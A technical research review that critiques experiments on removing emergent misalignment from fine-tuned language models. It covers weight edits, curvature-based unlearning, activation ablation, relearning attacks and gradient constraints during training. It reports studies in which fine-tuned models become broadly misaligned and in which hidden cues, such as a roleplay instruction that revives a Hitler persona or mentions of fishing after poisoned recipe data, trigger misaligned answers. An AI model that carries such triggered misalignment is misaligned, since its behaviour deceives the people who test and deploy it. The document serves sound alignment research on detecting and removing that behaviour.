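Anyone who still has the original weights can restore them, which for a LoRA fine-tune means dropping the adapter. Removal is harder when the original weights are unavailable, or when the fine-tune also taught something worth keeping. The relevant loss is then the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model on the skills to keep. This loss is lowest at the fine-tuned weights, and its curvature there determines how much an edit raises it. The write core's stiffness is instead measured at the original weights on general reference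 texts, so the two quantities could rank the same directions in opposite orders.

For skills that the model had before fine-tuning, the original model is the better reference. If the fine-tune damaged them, moving back repairs them.

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compares how stable two kinds of fine-tuned solution are under perturbation: a general one, where the model misbehaves on every topic, and a narrow one, where it misbehaves only on the topic it was trained on.

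Stability under random steps has more to do with which solution training reaches than with how hard that solution is to remove. A solution with this stability has low average curvature, but someone removing a behaviour chooses the direction of the step. With a million weights, a random step of length 1 typically moves only 0.001 along any given direction, so a model could easily keep a behaviour after that step and still lose it after a step of 0.1 in the right direction.

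A general solution could also be stable at the fine-tuned weights while the write core is stiff at the original weights. These findings wouldn't conflict, because the two measurements use different losses at different weights.

### How dominant the stiffest direction is

At least half of the write core's gradient power lies outside its stiffest direction, although Nadaf describes the stiffness as concentrated in one dominant direction. The stiffest direction has 20.6 times the gradient power of the flattest, and the participation ratio is 3.55, compared with 7.12 for the random core. With eight directions, a ratio of 3.55 implies that the stiffest has between 28% and 50% of the total gradient power. If gradient power grows as the square of curvature, as it does near the minimum, the stiffest direction has only about 4.5 times the curvature of the flattest, and a smaller share of the total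 curvature than of the gradient power.

Even a 90% share of the curvature wouldn't mean that one edit is enough to remove the behaviour, because much of the curvature could come from changes in the predictions that have nothing to do with misalignment. The behaviour that fine-tuning added along a direction also depends on how far the weights moved along it, which the curvature does not measure.

### Behavioural change per unit of capability loss

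Choosing an edit requires comparing what it does to the behaviour with what it does to everything else. Let m be the gradient of the misalignment margin at the fine-tuned weights, and let C be the Fisher information there on the skills to keep. A small edit d changes the margin by about mᵀd and costs about ½dᵀCd in KL divergence on those skills. The quantity to maximise is

R(d) = (dᵀ·m·mᵀ·d)/(dᵀCd)

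The numerator of R is the squared change in the margin, and the denominator is twice the increase in loss. Both are quadratic in d, so the length of the edit cancels and R depends only on its direction. R is largest when d is proportional to C⁻¹m, with the sign chosen to lower the margin. Changing the margin by t nats increases the loss by t²/(2R).

Suppose fine-tuning has moved a model along a stiff direction a and a flat direction b.

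| | Direction a | Direction b |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature at the original weights | 10 | 1 |
| Distance moved in fine-tuning | 1 | 2 |
| Effect on the margin per unit distance | 2 nats | 1 nat |
| Margin added by fine-tuning | 2 nats | 2 nats |
| Curvature for the kept skills, at the fine-tuned weights | 8 | 0.5 |
| Ratio R | 4/8 = 0.5 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| Cost of undoing the move | 4 | 1 |

Direction b is the better one to edit first, because removing 2 nats of margin along b raises the loss a quarter as much as removing them along a. Direction a has 91% of the original curvature and changes the margin more per unit distance, but it accounts for only half of the misalignment. The best edit combines the two directions. C⁻¹m is (0.25, 2), so moving 0.2 along a and 1.6 along b, each back towards the original weights, removes 2 nats and raises the loss by 0.8.

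If the kept skills hardly used direction a, and their curvature along it were 0.1, R along a would be 40 and the stiff direction would be the right one to edit. The curvature at the original weights is 10 in both cases, so we can't use it to choose which direction to edit.

The formula holds only for small edits, since m and C both change as the weights move. It also measures only the immediate increase in loss from lowering the margin, and a model might quickly relearn the behaviour even after an edit that barely raises the loss.

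### From Optimal Brain Surgeon to unlearning

Choosing edits by curvature goes back to Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method for shrinking networks that Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced. It deletes the weight whose loss does least damage and adjusts the others to compensate. *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, gives the cost of deleting weight wₘ as

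½·wₘ²/[H⁻¹]ₘₘ

This is the same calculation as before, with "set this weight to zero" in place of "lower the margin". For example, a Hessian for two weights with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) has an inverse with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). If the first weight is 1, deleting it and leaving the second alone raises the loss by ½ × 2 = 1. The formula gives an increase of ½, because the method also raises the second weight by 1. A direction can thus look stiff by itself, but editing along it can raise the loss less when other directions change too. Hassibi and Stork report that methods based on the size of the weights, or on a simpler use of second derivatives called Optimal Brain Damage, often remove the wrong weights.

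Unlike Optimal Brain Surgeon, machine unlearning targets a particular behaviour, because it tries to make a model forget chosen data. *AIM* (2026) limits how far each update may change the retained behaviour, and derives the best update as the inverse of the retained data's Fisher matrix times the gradient of the forgetting loss. This has the same form as C⁻¹m. The method edits the image-processing part of a multimodal model, and needs no retained images during the edit because it stores a Fisher matrix from the original fine-tuning.

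Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CBD*, replace the numerator with dᵀBd, where B is the Fisher information on the texts to forget. The best directions then solve

Bv = λ(C + μI)v

where λ is the ratio that direction v achieves and μ is a small positive constant. The constant is necessary because a matrix C estimated from a few hundred examples is zero along most directions, and any of those would otherwise seem free to edit. The price of using B is that it has no sign, so it counts a change towards worse answers as much as a change towards better ones.

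Xie and colleagues also found that protecting the retained data too strictly can block useful signal. When the texts to forget and to keep used nearly the same question templates, the losses on both fell together during training. Blocking every direction that the retained texts used would have blocked much of that signal. However, these results don't test ratio-guided removal, because Xie and colleagues left the main model's weights unchanged. They used these directions to train a small auxiliary model that detects relevant questions and diverts them from the main model.

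Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*, tested a similar ratio in ordinary fine-tuning. They divide an update's effect on the new task's activations by its effect on activations from text that the model generated itself, and shrink updates with a low ratio. After training on maths, Llama-2-7B's score on NQ Open, a set of factual questions, fell from 16.9 to 1.5 with ordinary LoRA but was 17.1 with their method. On TriviaQA, a second set, it fell from 52.5 to 45.1 with LoRA and to 49.2 with their method. This is good evidence that such a ratio can limit damage to existing skills, although the training was meant to add a skill, not remove one. Their ratio also depends only on an update's input direction, because the output direction u of a rank-one change u·vᵀ cancels. This version of the ratio therefore could not distinguish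 the write core's output directions from random ones.

Treating each weight separately takes less compute. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the size of each weight's gradient on the retained data and on the data to forget, and shrinks the edit to weights whose gradient is larger on the retained data. The method doesn't adjust other weights to compensate for each edit, which is how Optimal Brain Surgeon limits the increase in loss.

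Sometimes no good edit exists along a given direction. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that when the gradients for forgetting and retaining conflict strongly along a direction, any small enough step along it that improves one objective worsens the other. The proof treats one direction at a time, so a combination of directions might still do better.

### Editing memorised text by curvature

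Merullo and colleagues ran the most direct test of curvature-guided removal, in OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. For each weight matrix, they computed two tables averaged over about 20 million tokens, one of products between input activations and the other of products between output gradients. They then estimated the Fisher information with an approximation called K-FAC, which multiplies the two tables. They used this estimate to split each weight matrix into rank-one components, each with its own estimated curvature. They kept enough of the stiffest components to account for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They did this to two matrices in each of three feed-forward blocks.

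To measure recitation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested memorised historical quotations, using the last 8 tokens. For comparison, they trained a mask that switches off individual weights to make the model forget chosen passages. A second comparison method deleted each matrix's smallest singular components, which requires no curvature estimate.

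| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature components | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Trained mask | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Small singular components | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so the curvature edit raised the loss by about 0.18 nats per token. It worked much better than the mask on quotations, which neither method had used as examples. But the singular-value edit did about as well without measuring curvature, so this experiment alone doesn't show that curvature is needed. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of quotations were still recited, compared with 39.6%.

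The edit damaged some abilities more than others. The edited model kept 95 to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93 to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept only 74 to 86% on factual questions without a source text, and 66 to 74% on maths. In one word problem it wrote out the same reasoning as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact, and on naming companies' chief executives it fell by 78% relative to the original model.

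The ratio R helps explain why the edit reduced recitation and why it also harmed arithmetic and recall of rare facts. Deleting directions that the model barely uses on ordinary text removes a lot of recitation while raising average loss only slightly. Arithmetic and rare facts seem to depend on similarly specialised directions. They probably made up too little of the 20 million tokens to raise the estimated curvature much, so the edit deleted those directions too. A developer who wanted to keep arithmetic would need to give it more weight when estimating C.

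It is unclear whether the same edit would delete Nadaf's write core. Its curvature is seven times that of a random direction, but this could still be far below the cutoff, because a few very stiff directions can account for most of the total curvature.

Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memorised text, and they expect that further training could bring it back. Starting the prompt at a different point in the passage was enough to raise the average length of exact recitation from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

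## Editing after training and testing whether the behaviour returns

Misalignment, like memorised text, might survive an edit that suppresses it. Nadaf tested for this by editing weights after training and then trying to revive the behaviour. Three edits failed to remove it, but none targeted the stiff write core, and this kind of edit could hardly pass the test for whether the behaviour returns.

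### Three edits with the same projection

All three edits act on the two matrices per layer that add to the residual stream. For such a matrix W and a set of perpendicular unit vectors U, the edit is

W → W − U(UᵀW)

After the edit, the matrix can't add anything along U. For example, if U is the single direction (0.6, 0.8) and the original matrix would have added (1, 0) to the residual stream, the edited matrix adds (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to U. Nadaf scored the edits with log-probability margins and did not sample answers from the edited models.

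The separability edit concerns the difference between a tendency to behave badly and the ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf extracted the tendency in the same way as the carrier, using one prompt that described a misaligned assistant and another that described an aligned one. For the ability, both prompts described a helpful assistant, but one asked it to quote a villain and the other a neutral character. Removing the portrayal directions from the tendency direction left about 99% of it. Nadaf then projected this remainder out of six matrices in the untouched model, two in each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

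A useful edit would lower the misalignment margin more than the in-character margin. The in-character margin compares capable in-character text, such as a villain's dialogue, with a refusal or evasion of similar length. Nadaf defines selectivity as the drop in the misalignment margin minus the drop in the in-character margin. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23 nats and the in-character margin by 0.46, so selectivity was −0.23, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.35. Projecting out a random direction gave a selectivity of −0.12.

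That interval includes zero, and it is probably too narrow because it treats several rows from the same prompt as independent. When Nadaf counted prompts instead, he got a selectivity of −0.30 and found that the experiment was too small to rule out effects large enough to matter. The larger problem is that the edited model was already well behaved. Fine-tuning raises an organism's misalignment margin by about 30 nats, but none of the directions in this experiment lowered the untouched model's margin by more than 0.42 nats.

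The adapter edit starts from misaligned models. Nadaf took the weight change in each published organism and subtracted the part that writes along the carrier, using 12 directions pooled from three layers. As a control, Nadaf subtracted a random component of the same size. The edit lowered the misalignment margin by only 0.03 to 0.15 nats. In two of the three organisms, the margin for the narrow task fell further. Subtracting the random component also shifted the misalignment margin in two organisms.

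The subtracted part made up only 0.3% of the weight change. If that is a share of the squared size, it is close to the 0.23% we would expect 12 random directions out of 5,120 to hold, so the organisms had hardly used the carrier's directions as output directions. The subtraction removed at most 0.5% of the effect, but because it deleted so little of the weight change, this does not show that the effect is hard to remove.

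The writer edit projects the same 12 directions out of the same six matrices in the untouched model, which removes well under 1% of those matrices by size. The edited model's perplexity on held-out text was 17.3, but Nadaf does not report the unedited model's perplexity, so this rules out only severe damage.

| Edit | Model edited | What it projects out | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Untouched model, six matrices | Tendency to misbehave, minus the ability to portray it | Random direction | Selectivity −0.23, interval spans zero |
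| Adapter | Three organisms, every residual-writing matrix the adapter changes | 12 carrier directions | Random component of equal size | Margin falls by 0.03 to 0.15 nats |
| Writer | Untouched model, six matrices | 12 carrier directions | Random direction in the return test | Responds again at the same dose, 0.15 |

### The write core was never edited

Nadaf points out that the three failures amount to one geometric fact, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Every edit takes directions found in the activations and assumes that the same coordinates describe where the weights write the behaviour. Nadaf reports that these directions overlap only about as much as chance would predict with the misalignment direction in the outputs through which a low-rank update changes behaviour. That comparison comes from an earlier version of the experiment and has no interval or recorded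 sample size, but the 0.3% share is consistent with it.

Fine-tuning makes much more use of the write core. In another fine-tune of the same model, the write core's eight directions held 17.1% of the squared size of the update's output factors, about a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance. Nadaf never measured the overlap between the write core and the carrier, but this figure allows a rough estimate. If about 17% of an organism's update lies in the write core and only 0.3% of the whole update lies along the carrier, then at most about 2% of the write-core part can lie along the carrier, unless other parts of the update cancel it. The figures come from different fine-tunes, but the estimate suggests that the edits left the write core almost intact.

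Nadaf restricted changes to the write core during one fine-tune but never edited it after training, so the failed edits are not evidence that stiff directions resist removal. A direct test would subtract the write-core part of a published organism's update and compare the result with subtracting eight random directions, which would need no new training. The comparison should include damage to other skills, since deleting 17% of an update is likely to change much more than the persona.

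A more principled way to get from activations to weights is to use a gradient. Let h be the residual stream at some layer and u a carrier direction, so that hᵀu is the amount of the carrier present. The gradient of hᵀu with respect to the weights gives the weight change that alters this amount fastest, counting contributions from all earlier layers. Nadaf estimates that computing this gradient would take one backward pass per prompt, but did not try it.

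### How the return test works

In this report, removal means making a behaviour harder to bring back, while suppression means only stopping it from showing. Nadaf tried to tell them apart with a five-part test that injected the carrier into the model after the writer edit.

1. **Dose.** At layers 18, 24 and 30, Nadaf adds the carrier's leading direction to the residual stream. A dose of 0.15 means that the added vector is 15% as long as a typical residual-stream vector at that layer. The doses are 0, 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30.
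2. **Onset.** This is the smallest dose that raises the average misalignment margin by more than 4 nats above the same model's margin at zero dose.
3. **Slope.** For each of 75 prompts, Nadaf fits a line to the margin as the dose rises. The slope ratio divides the edited model's average slope by the unedited model's.
4. **Re-extraction.** The edit might have moved the persona to a new direction, in which case injecting the old one would prove little. Nadaf therefore extracts the carrier again from the edited model and injects that too.
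5. **Random arm.** Injecting a random direction shows whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect.

If the edit had removed the behaviour, the edited model should need a larger dose or respond less steeply.

| Model | Direction injected | Slope (nats per unit dose) | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Carrier | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Carrier | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Re-extracted carrier | 76.1 | 0.15 |
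| Unedited | Re-extracted carrier | 63.2 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Random | 1.1 | Not reached |

The onset did not change, but the slope ratio was 1.21 (interval 1.12 to 1.37), so the edited model was slightly more responsive than the unedited one. About 97% of the re-extracted carrier lay inside the subspace the edit had cleared. Nadaf concludes that the edit was suppression rather than removal.

The onset is a coarse measure. Any crossing above 0.075 and up to 0.15 counts as 0.15, so the required dose could have almost doubled without changing the result. Crossing the threshold also doesn't mean that the model misbehaves. When Nadaf injected the carrier into the unedited model and had a judge grade its answers, only 0.3% were misaligned at a dose of 0.15, compared with 45.4% at 0.30. The slope is the better measure, and it clearly shows no loss of sensitivity.

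### Why an unchanged onset is close to expected

The test's main weakness is that it bypasses the edit. The edit stops six matrices from writing along the carrier, but the injection then adds the carrier to the stream directly. The later layers still read the stream through unedited matrices, so they should respond much as before. We would therefore expect a nearly unchanged onset even if the six matrices had been writing a great deal along the carrier before the edit.

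The re-extraction has a similar problem. The residual stream at layer 18 contains the outputs of 38 writing matrices. The edit changed only two of those matrices, so the other 36 could still write along the carrier. Most of the carrier that Nadaf describes as having "re-formed" was probably never removed. Nadaf acknowledges in an appendix that earlier layers can supply the carrier without using the edited matrices, and that the 97% figure describes the activations, not weights growing back.

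The slope ratio above 1 is harder to explain. The edited matrices in layers 24 and 30 may normally counteract part of an injected vector, so that removing their output along the carrier makes the injection more effective. Nadaf did not test this.

The test could detect a different kind of edit, one that stops later layers from reading the carrier. For an edit to the writing matrices, a fairer test would be to fine-tune the edited and unedited models on the same bad advice and compare how many examples each needs to reach the same misalignment margin. This would directly measure whether the edit made the behaviour harder to bring back. Nadaf did no training in these experiments.

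Nadaf also tried an inoculation-style prompt, which presents bad behaviour as expected, on the edited model without any injection. According to the paper's main text, the misalignment margin rises above the onset threshold, but according to the appendix it rises without crossing the threshold, and the appendix's table lists the onset as not reached. The appendix refers to the main text for the size of the rise, but the main text gives no number. The paper also reports no run of the unedited model with the same prompt, so even a clear rise could be the prompt's ordinary effect. This result can't support the claim that the edit hid the behaviour behind a trigger.

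### Removing directions while the model generates

Editing activations worked better than editing weights. Nadaf subtracted the carrier from the residual stream of a published model organism at the same three layers while the model generated answers. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of about a third (interval 17% to 52%). Subtracting a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 28.2%. Because this test graded a misaligned model's answers, it is better evidence about behaviour than the margins in the weight edits.

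The difference from the writer edit makes sense because subtracting the carrier from the stream removes everything earlier layers have written along it, while the writer edit removes only what six matrices add. Two-thirds of the misalignment still survived. The organism may also express it through other directions, or later layers may restore part of what the subtraction removes. Nadaf's measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

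Nadaf reports that Soligo and colleagues got a much larger effect in 2025. They found their direction by comparing a misaligned organism's activations with those of the original model. Removing it at every layer cut one organism's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it only at layer 24 cut them to 4%. Removing the same direction from organisms trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

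Soligo and colleagues removed about three-quarters of the misalignment by editing one layer, while Nadaf removed about a third by editing three, so the number of layers can't be the whole reason Nadaf's ablation was weaker. A direction taken from the misaligned model may match its misbehaviour better than a carrier extracted before any fine-tuning. The studies used different model organisms and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

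Soligo and colleagues also removed their direction from the fine-tune's own weight update, and the rate fell from 17% to 13%. Unlike the adapter edit, this visibly changed behaviour, which is another reason not to conclude that weight edits after training must fail.

Ablation during generation only suppresses the behaviour. The weights don't change, so the full behaviour comes back as soon as someone runs the model without the ablation. This may be good enough for a company that serves a model from its own computers, but it offers little protection once the weights are public.

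### Misalignment that needs a trigger

A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to standard questions can still misbehave in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three common remedies: mixing bad data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the eight standard questions, with and without cues from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, one cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

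| Model and training | Misaligned, standard prompt | Misaligned, prompt with a training cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

Cues unrelated to code can also trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

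Presenting insecure code as course material had seemed to prevent most of the broad effect, but some of it appeared in GPT-4.1 when the prompt mentioned a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same prompt. GPT-4o models trained on the course material reached only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

Training on harmless data afterwards comes closest to repairing a finished model, and the evidence of hidden misalignment is weakest for this method. The 0.41% rate of misaligned answers with the cue is about ten times the rate without it, but is only about 10 answers out of 2,400 if it covers all three training runs. The untouched model gave no misaligned answers. Harmless training therefore removed nearly all the misbehaviour that these prompts could reveal, though other prompts might reveal more.

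Changing the training prompts can create a trigger that produces the behaviour more often than ordinary training did. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset of 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name in the dataset's distinctive format. They then trained with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without that instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in some of them.

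A behavioural loss depends on the texts used to compute it, so a developer who edits a persona should measure both the loss and the rate of misaligned answers on prompts that resemble the bad training data.

### Making the edited point flat

An edit can also fail because a little further training reverses it. Sharpness-aware unlearning tries to prevent this by moving the model to weights where small changes do little to restore the unwanted content ("sharp" is the usual term in this literature for what this report calls stiff). The relevant curvature is that of the forgetting loss at the edited weights. This loss is low when the model no longer produces the content.

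Suppose two edits remove some content equally well and both end at a minimum of the forgetting loss. If the curvature along the retraining direction is a hundredth as large after one edit as after the other, retraining has to move the weights ten times as far to raise the forgetting loss by the same amount.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat retraining as an opponent who may change the weights by any δ of length up to ρ. They choose the weights w to minimise

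max ℓ_f(w + δ) + λ·ℓ_r(w)

where the maximum is over all allowed changes δ, ℓ_f is the forgetting loss, ℓ_r is the loss on material to keep, and λ sets the balance between them. Let g be the gradient of ℓ_f. For small ρ, the worst change is a step of length ρ along g, so the maximum is about

ℓ_f(w) + ρ‖g‖

The extra term penalises slope. Its gradient is Hg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian of ℓ_f, so the update depends on curvature. The algorithm does not need to compute H. It takes the step, computes the gradient of the forgetting loss at the resulting weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

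Fan and colleagues argue that this drives the curvature along g to zero, but that doesn't follow from the formula. At a solution, the gradients of all the terms must sum to zero, but the curvature term can remain non-zero if the other terms' gradients balance its gradient. Even if the curvature along g were zero, H could still be large along other directions that retraining might use.

The method slows relearning. Fan and colleagues made the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B-beta forget hazardous biology using negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the unwanted material as examples of bad answers. They then retrained the model on a few examples of that material. The score below is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, so higher is better.

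| Unlearning method | Before retraining | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| With the sharpness-aware step | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| With random weight changes | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| With a slope penalty | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| With a curvature penalty | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

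The sharpness-aware step gave the best protection in every column after retraining, but lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 0.44 to 0.42. It made relearning harder but did not prevent it, since 60 examples were enough to undo most of the forgetting.

It is less clear that low curvature is the reason. The slope penalty is the first-order version of the sharpness-aware step, yet after three passes it scored 0.43, compared with 0.59 for the sharpness-aware step. Penalising curvature directly also did worse than the sharpness-aware step, though the penalty strengths may not have been equally well chosen. Fan and colleagues show that the loss looks flatter in plots along two random directions, but such plots, like the width of a safety basin, reflect only average curvature.

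They also tested RMU, which unlearns by changing only layers 5, 6 and 7, and found it less robust to retraining than NPO with the sharpness-aware step. They attribute this to RMU editing only three layers while the attacker can retrain all of them. The writer edit also changed only three layers, so even if it had worked at first, training might have reversed it about as easily.

In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to models that describe images. Their method, SARE, is meant to stop a model from mentioning objects that are not in the picture. They compared it with an earlier unlearning method, EFUF, by retraining models treated with each method on 140 of the unwanted examples. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an absent object.

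| Model | Before unlearning | Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of the improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.4 | EFUF | 41.8 | 48.9 | 93% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.4 | SARE | 34.4 | 34.6 | 1% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B | 69.6 | EFUF | 43.6 | 59.1 | 60% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B | 69.6 | SARE | 37.3 | 45.8 | 26% |

SARE kept nearly all of its improvement in one model and about three-quarters in the other. A separate LoRA fine-tune reversed more of the improvement, 23% in LLaVA and 31% in mPLUG-Owl. Most of the improvement therefore survived, but how much depended on the model and the later training.

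Neither experiment involved a persona, but the same reasoning applies to the write core when an edit returns a misaligned model to its original weights, where Nadaf found the write core to be stiff. If the changes in the model's predictions along the write core are the misaligned ones, stiffness would make the behaviour easier to retrain, but the KL loss cannot show whether they are.

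## Constraining the directions during training

Nadaf tested the stiff write core directly by preventing a fine-tune from writing along it. The constraint held, but the model still became almost as misaligned as it did without the constraint.

### Blocking the write core

Nadaf fine-tuned the model three times on reckless financial advice, using the same batches in the same order. Each run lasted 375 steps and trained LoRA adapters on the two matrices per layer that write into the residual stream. The first run had no constraint. In the second, Nadaf changed the gradient of every B matrix before each step:

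∇B → ∇B − W(Wᵀ∇B)

The columns of W are the write core's eight output directions, so this removes the part of the gradient that lies along them. The third run did the same with eight random directions. Nadaf had measured curvature along directions that each pair an output direction with particular inputs. The constraint is broader because it blocks the output direction for every input.

The weights can still move into the core after the gradient is projected, because Adam rescales each weight's step. Suppose the blocked direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the projected gradient is (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to it. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, along (−1, 1), which has a component of 0.2 along the blocked direction. Nadaf therefore checked the finished adapters. The write core's share of the squared size of the B matrices was 17.1% in the unconstrained run and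 0.08% in the constrained run, below the 0.16% expected by chance.

| | No constraint | Write core blocked | Random core blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment margin (nats) | −34.61 | −35.15 | −34.76 |
| In-character margin (nats) | 9.31 | 3.50 | 9.56 |
| Misaligned answers | 22.6% | 20.9% | Not scored |

Blocking the write core lowered the misalignment margin by 0.541 nats, compared with 0.149 for the random core. The one-sided p-value is 0.033 if the 195 pairs of answers are treated as independent. Grouping them by prompt gives a fall of 0.647 nats and a p-value of 0.052. Only slightly more than half of the pairs moved in the expected direction. The share of misaligned answers also fell by 1.7 percentage points, but this could easily be chance, because with 700 answers per run the standard error of the difference is at least 2.2 points.

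The constraint prevented only about 1% of the rise in margin that fine-tuning produced. Before fine-tuning, the model's margin on the same 195 pairs is −79.4, so fine-tuning raised it by about 45 nats. The 1% figure is a rough estimate because it combines margins from two separate runs, and Nadaf does not calculate it.

The 1% figure may understate the effect on misalignment, because harmless training also raises the margin. In other fine-tunes, scored on a smaller set of prompts, a mixture of bad data raised the margin by 44.4 nats and a harmless mixture by 38.0. If only about 6 nats of the rise here was specific to bad data, the write core's advantage over the random core would be about 6% of those 6 nats.

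### What the result suggests about stiffness

Training reached nearly the same margin without the write core, although the core has high curvature and is heavily used. High curvature and heavy use therefore did not identify directions that training needed to produce the behaviour. The core may still contribute a lot to misalignment in an ordinary fine-tune, because training can find a substitute when the core is unavailable.

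A small example shows how a substitute can work. Let a behaviour's strength be a + 0.1b, and let the fine-tuning loss be ½(a + 0.1b − 1)², which is lowest when the strength is 1. The curvature is 1 along a and 0.01 along b, so plain gradient descent mostly moves a, the stiff direction. If a constraint holds a at zero, training can still reach full strength by moving b to 10, but it takes about 100 times as many steps. Adam partly evens out the step sizes, which would reduce this factor to about 11.

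Blocking a stiff direction might therefore slow the learning of a behaviour without preventing it. Nadaf's experiment would probably have missed this, because it measured the margin only at the end of training. In separate fine-tunes on insecure code, the margin had risen by an average of 37.4 nats at step 20 and by only 39.5 nats at step 375, so even a run that learned ten times more slowly could have caught up by the end. Measuring the constrained runs every few steps would show whether blocking the stiff directions slowed learning.

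The constraint had a much larger effect on the in-character margin, which fell by 5.8 nats. Nadaf had required in advance that the misalignment margin fall further, so the constraint failed the test. Nadaf describes the fall as a loss of the ability to portray a capable bad author. This is uncertain because the experiment has no in-character score for the untouched model. The constraint deletes nothing from the original weights, so both fine-tunes may have raised the in-character margin, the constrained one by less.

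The two margins also partly measure the same thing, since both rise when text by a bad author becomes more likely. A run with a weaker constraint could have shown whether they always fall together. Nadaf planned such a run, which would have removed four-fifths of the gradient's component along the core, but did not carry it out.

Other evidence also suggests that heavily used weight directions serve many purposes. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) identified the dominant directions in which alignment training had changed a model's weights, then kept only the part of later fine-tunes that lay along them. Keeping this part made useful fine-tunes more useful and harmful fine-tunes more harmful than keeping random parts of equal size. The paper concludes that the directions reflect general learning rather than safety. The write core could also serve many purposes, which would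 explain why blocking it affected the in-character margin more than misalignment.

### Removing the carrier from the activations

Constraining the carrier had a much stronger effect. Nadaf projected it out of the residual stream at layers 18, 24 and 30 throughout a fine-tune. This also removed the carrier component from the gradient passing back to earlier layers. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results depend on what the weights had learned, not on an edit made while the model answered.

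The table includes two more runs that applied the constraint to the weight gradient. In the last two columns, 1 means the model always gave the kind of answer it was trained to give in its own domain.

| Constraint | Misaligned, unconstrained | Misaligned, constrained | Narrow task, unconstrained | Narrow task, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier removed from activations | 27.7% | 0.0% | 0.902 | 0.000 |
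| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.7% | 27.5% | 0.902 | 0.894 |
| Carrier removed from weight gradient | 26.7% | 26.6% | 0.801 | 0.819 |
| Only the carrier kept in weight gradient | 26.7% | 11.5% | 0.801 | 0.507 |

The zero in the first row covers 2,100 answers from three training runs. It held when Nadaf trained on extreme-sports advice instead, and when Nadaf first removed the part of the carrier that overlaps with the model's default assistant direction. After a second pass through the data, the rate was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% without the constraint. The answers were more coherent than the unconstrained model's, so the low rate was not just a result of the projection damaging the model. However, the random control was not usage-matched.

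This success is weak evidence about stiffness, because the sevenfold figure applies only to the write core. The most effective constraint acted on directions whose stiffness is unknown, and blocking the directions known to be stiff achieved very little.

### Why losing the narrow task is ambiguous

The projection also eliminated the behaviour that fine-tuning was meant to teach. Nadaf had allowed the narrow-task score to fall by at most 5 percentage points, but it fell by 90. The projection may therefore remove much more than broad misalignment, but the score cannot show what else it removes.

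Misalignment and the narrow-task score are both based on the same alignment score, which runs from 0 to 100. An answer outside the training domain counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 and is coherent. An answer inside the domain counts as performing the bad task if it scores below 50. If a constraint made every answer score 90, both measures would fall to zero, so they couldn't distinguish whether the constraint had removed a reckless persona, removed the ability to write as any bad character, or stopped the model from learning anything from the data.

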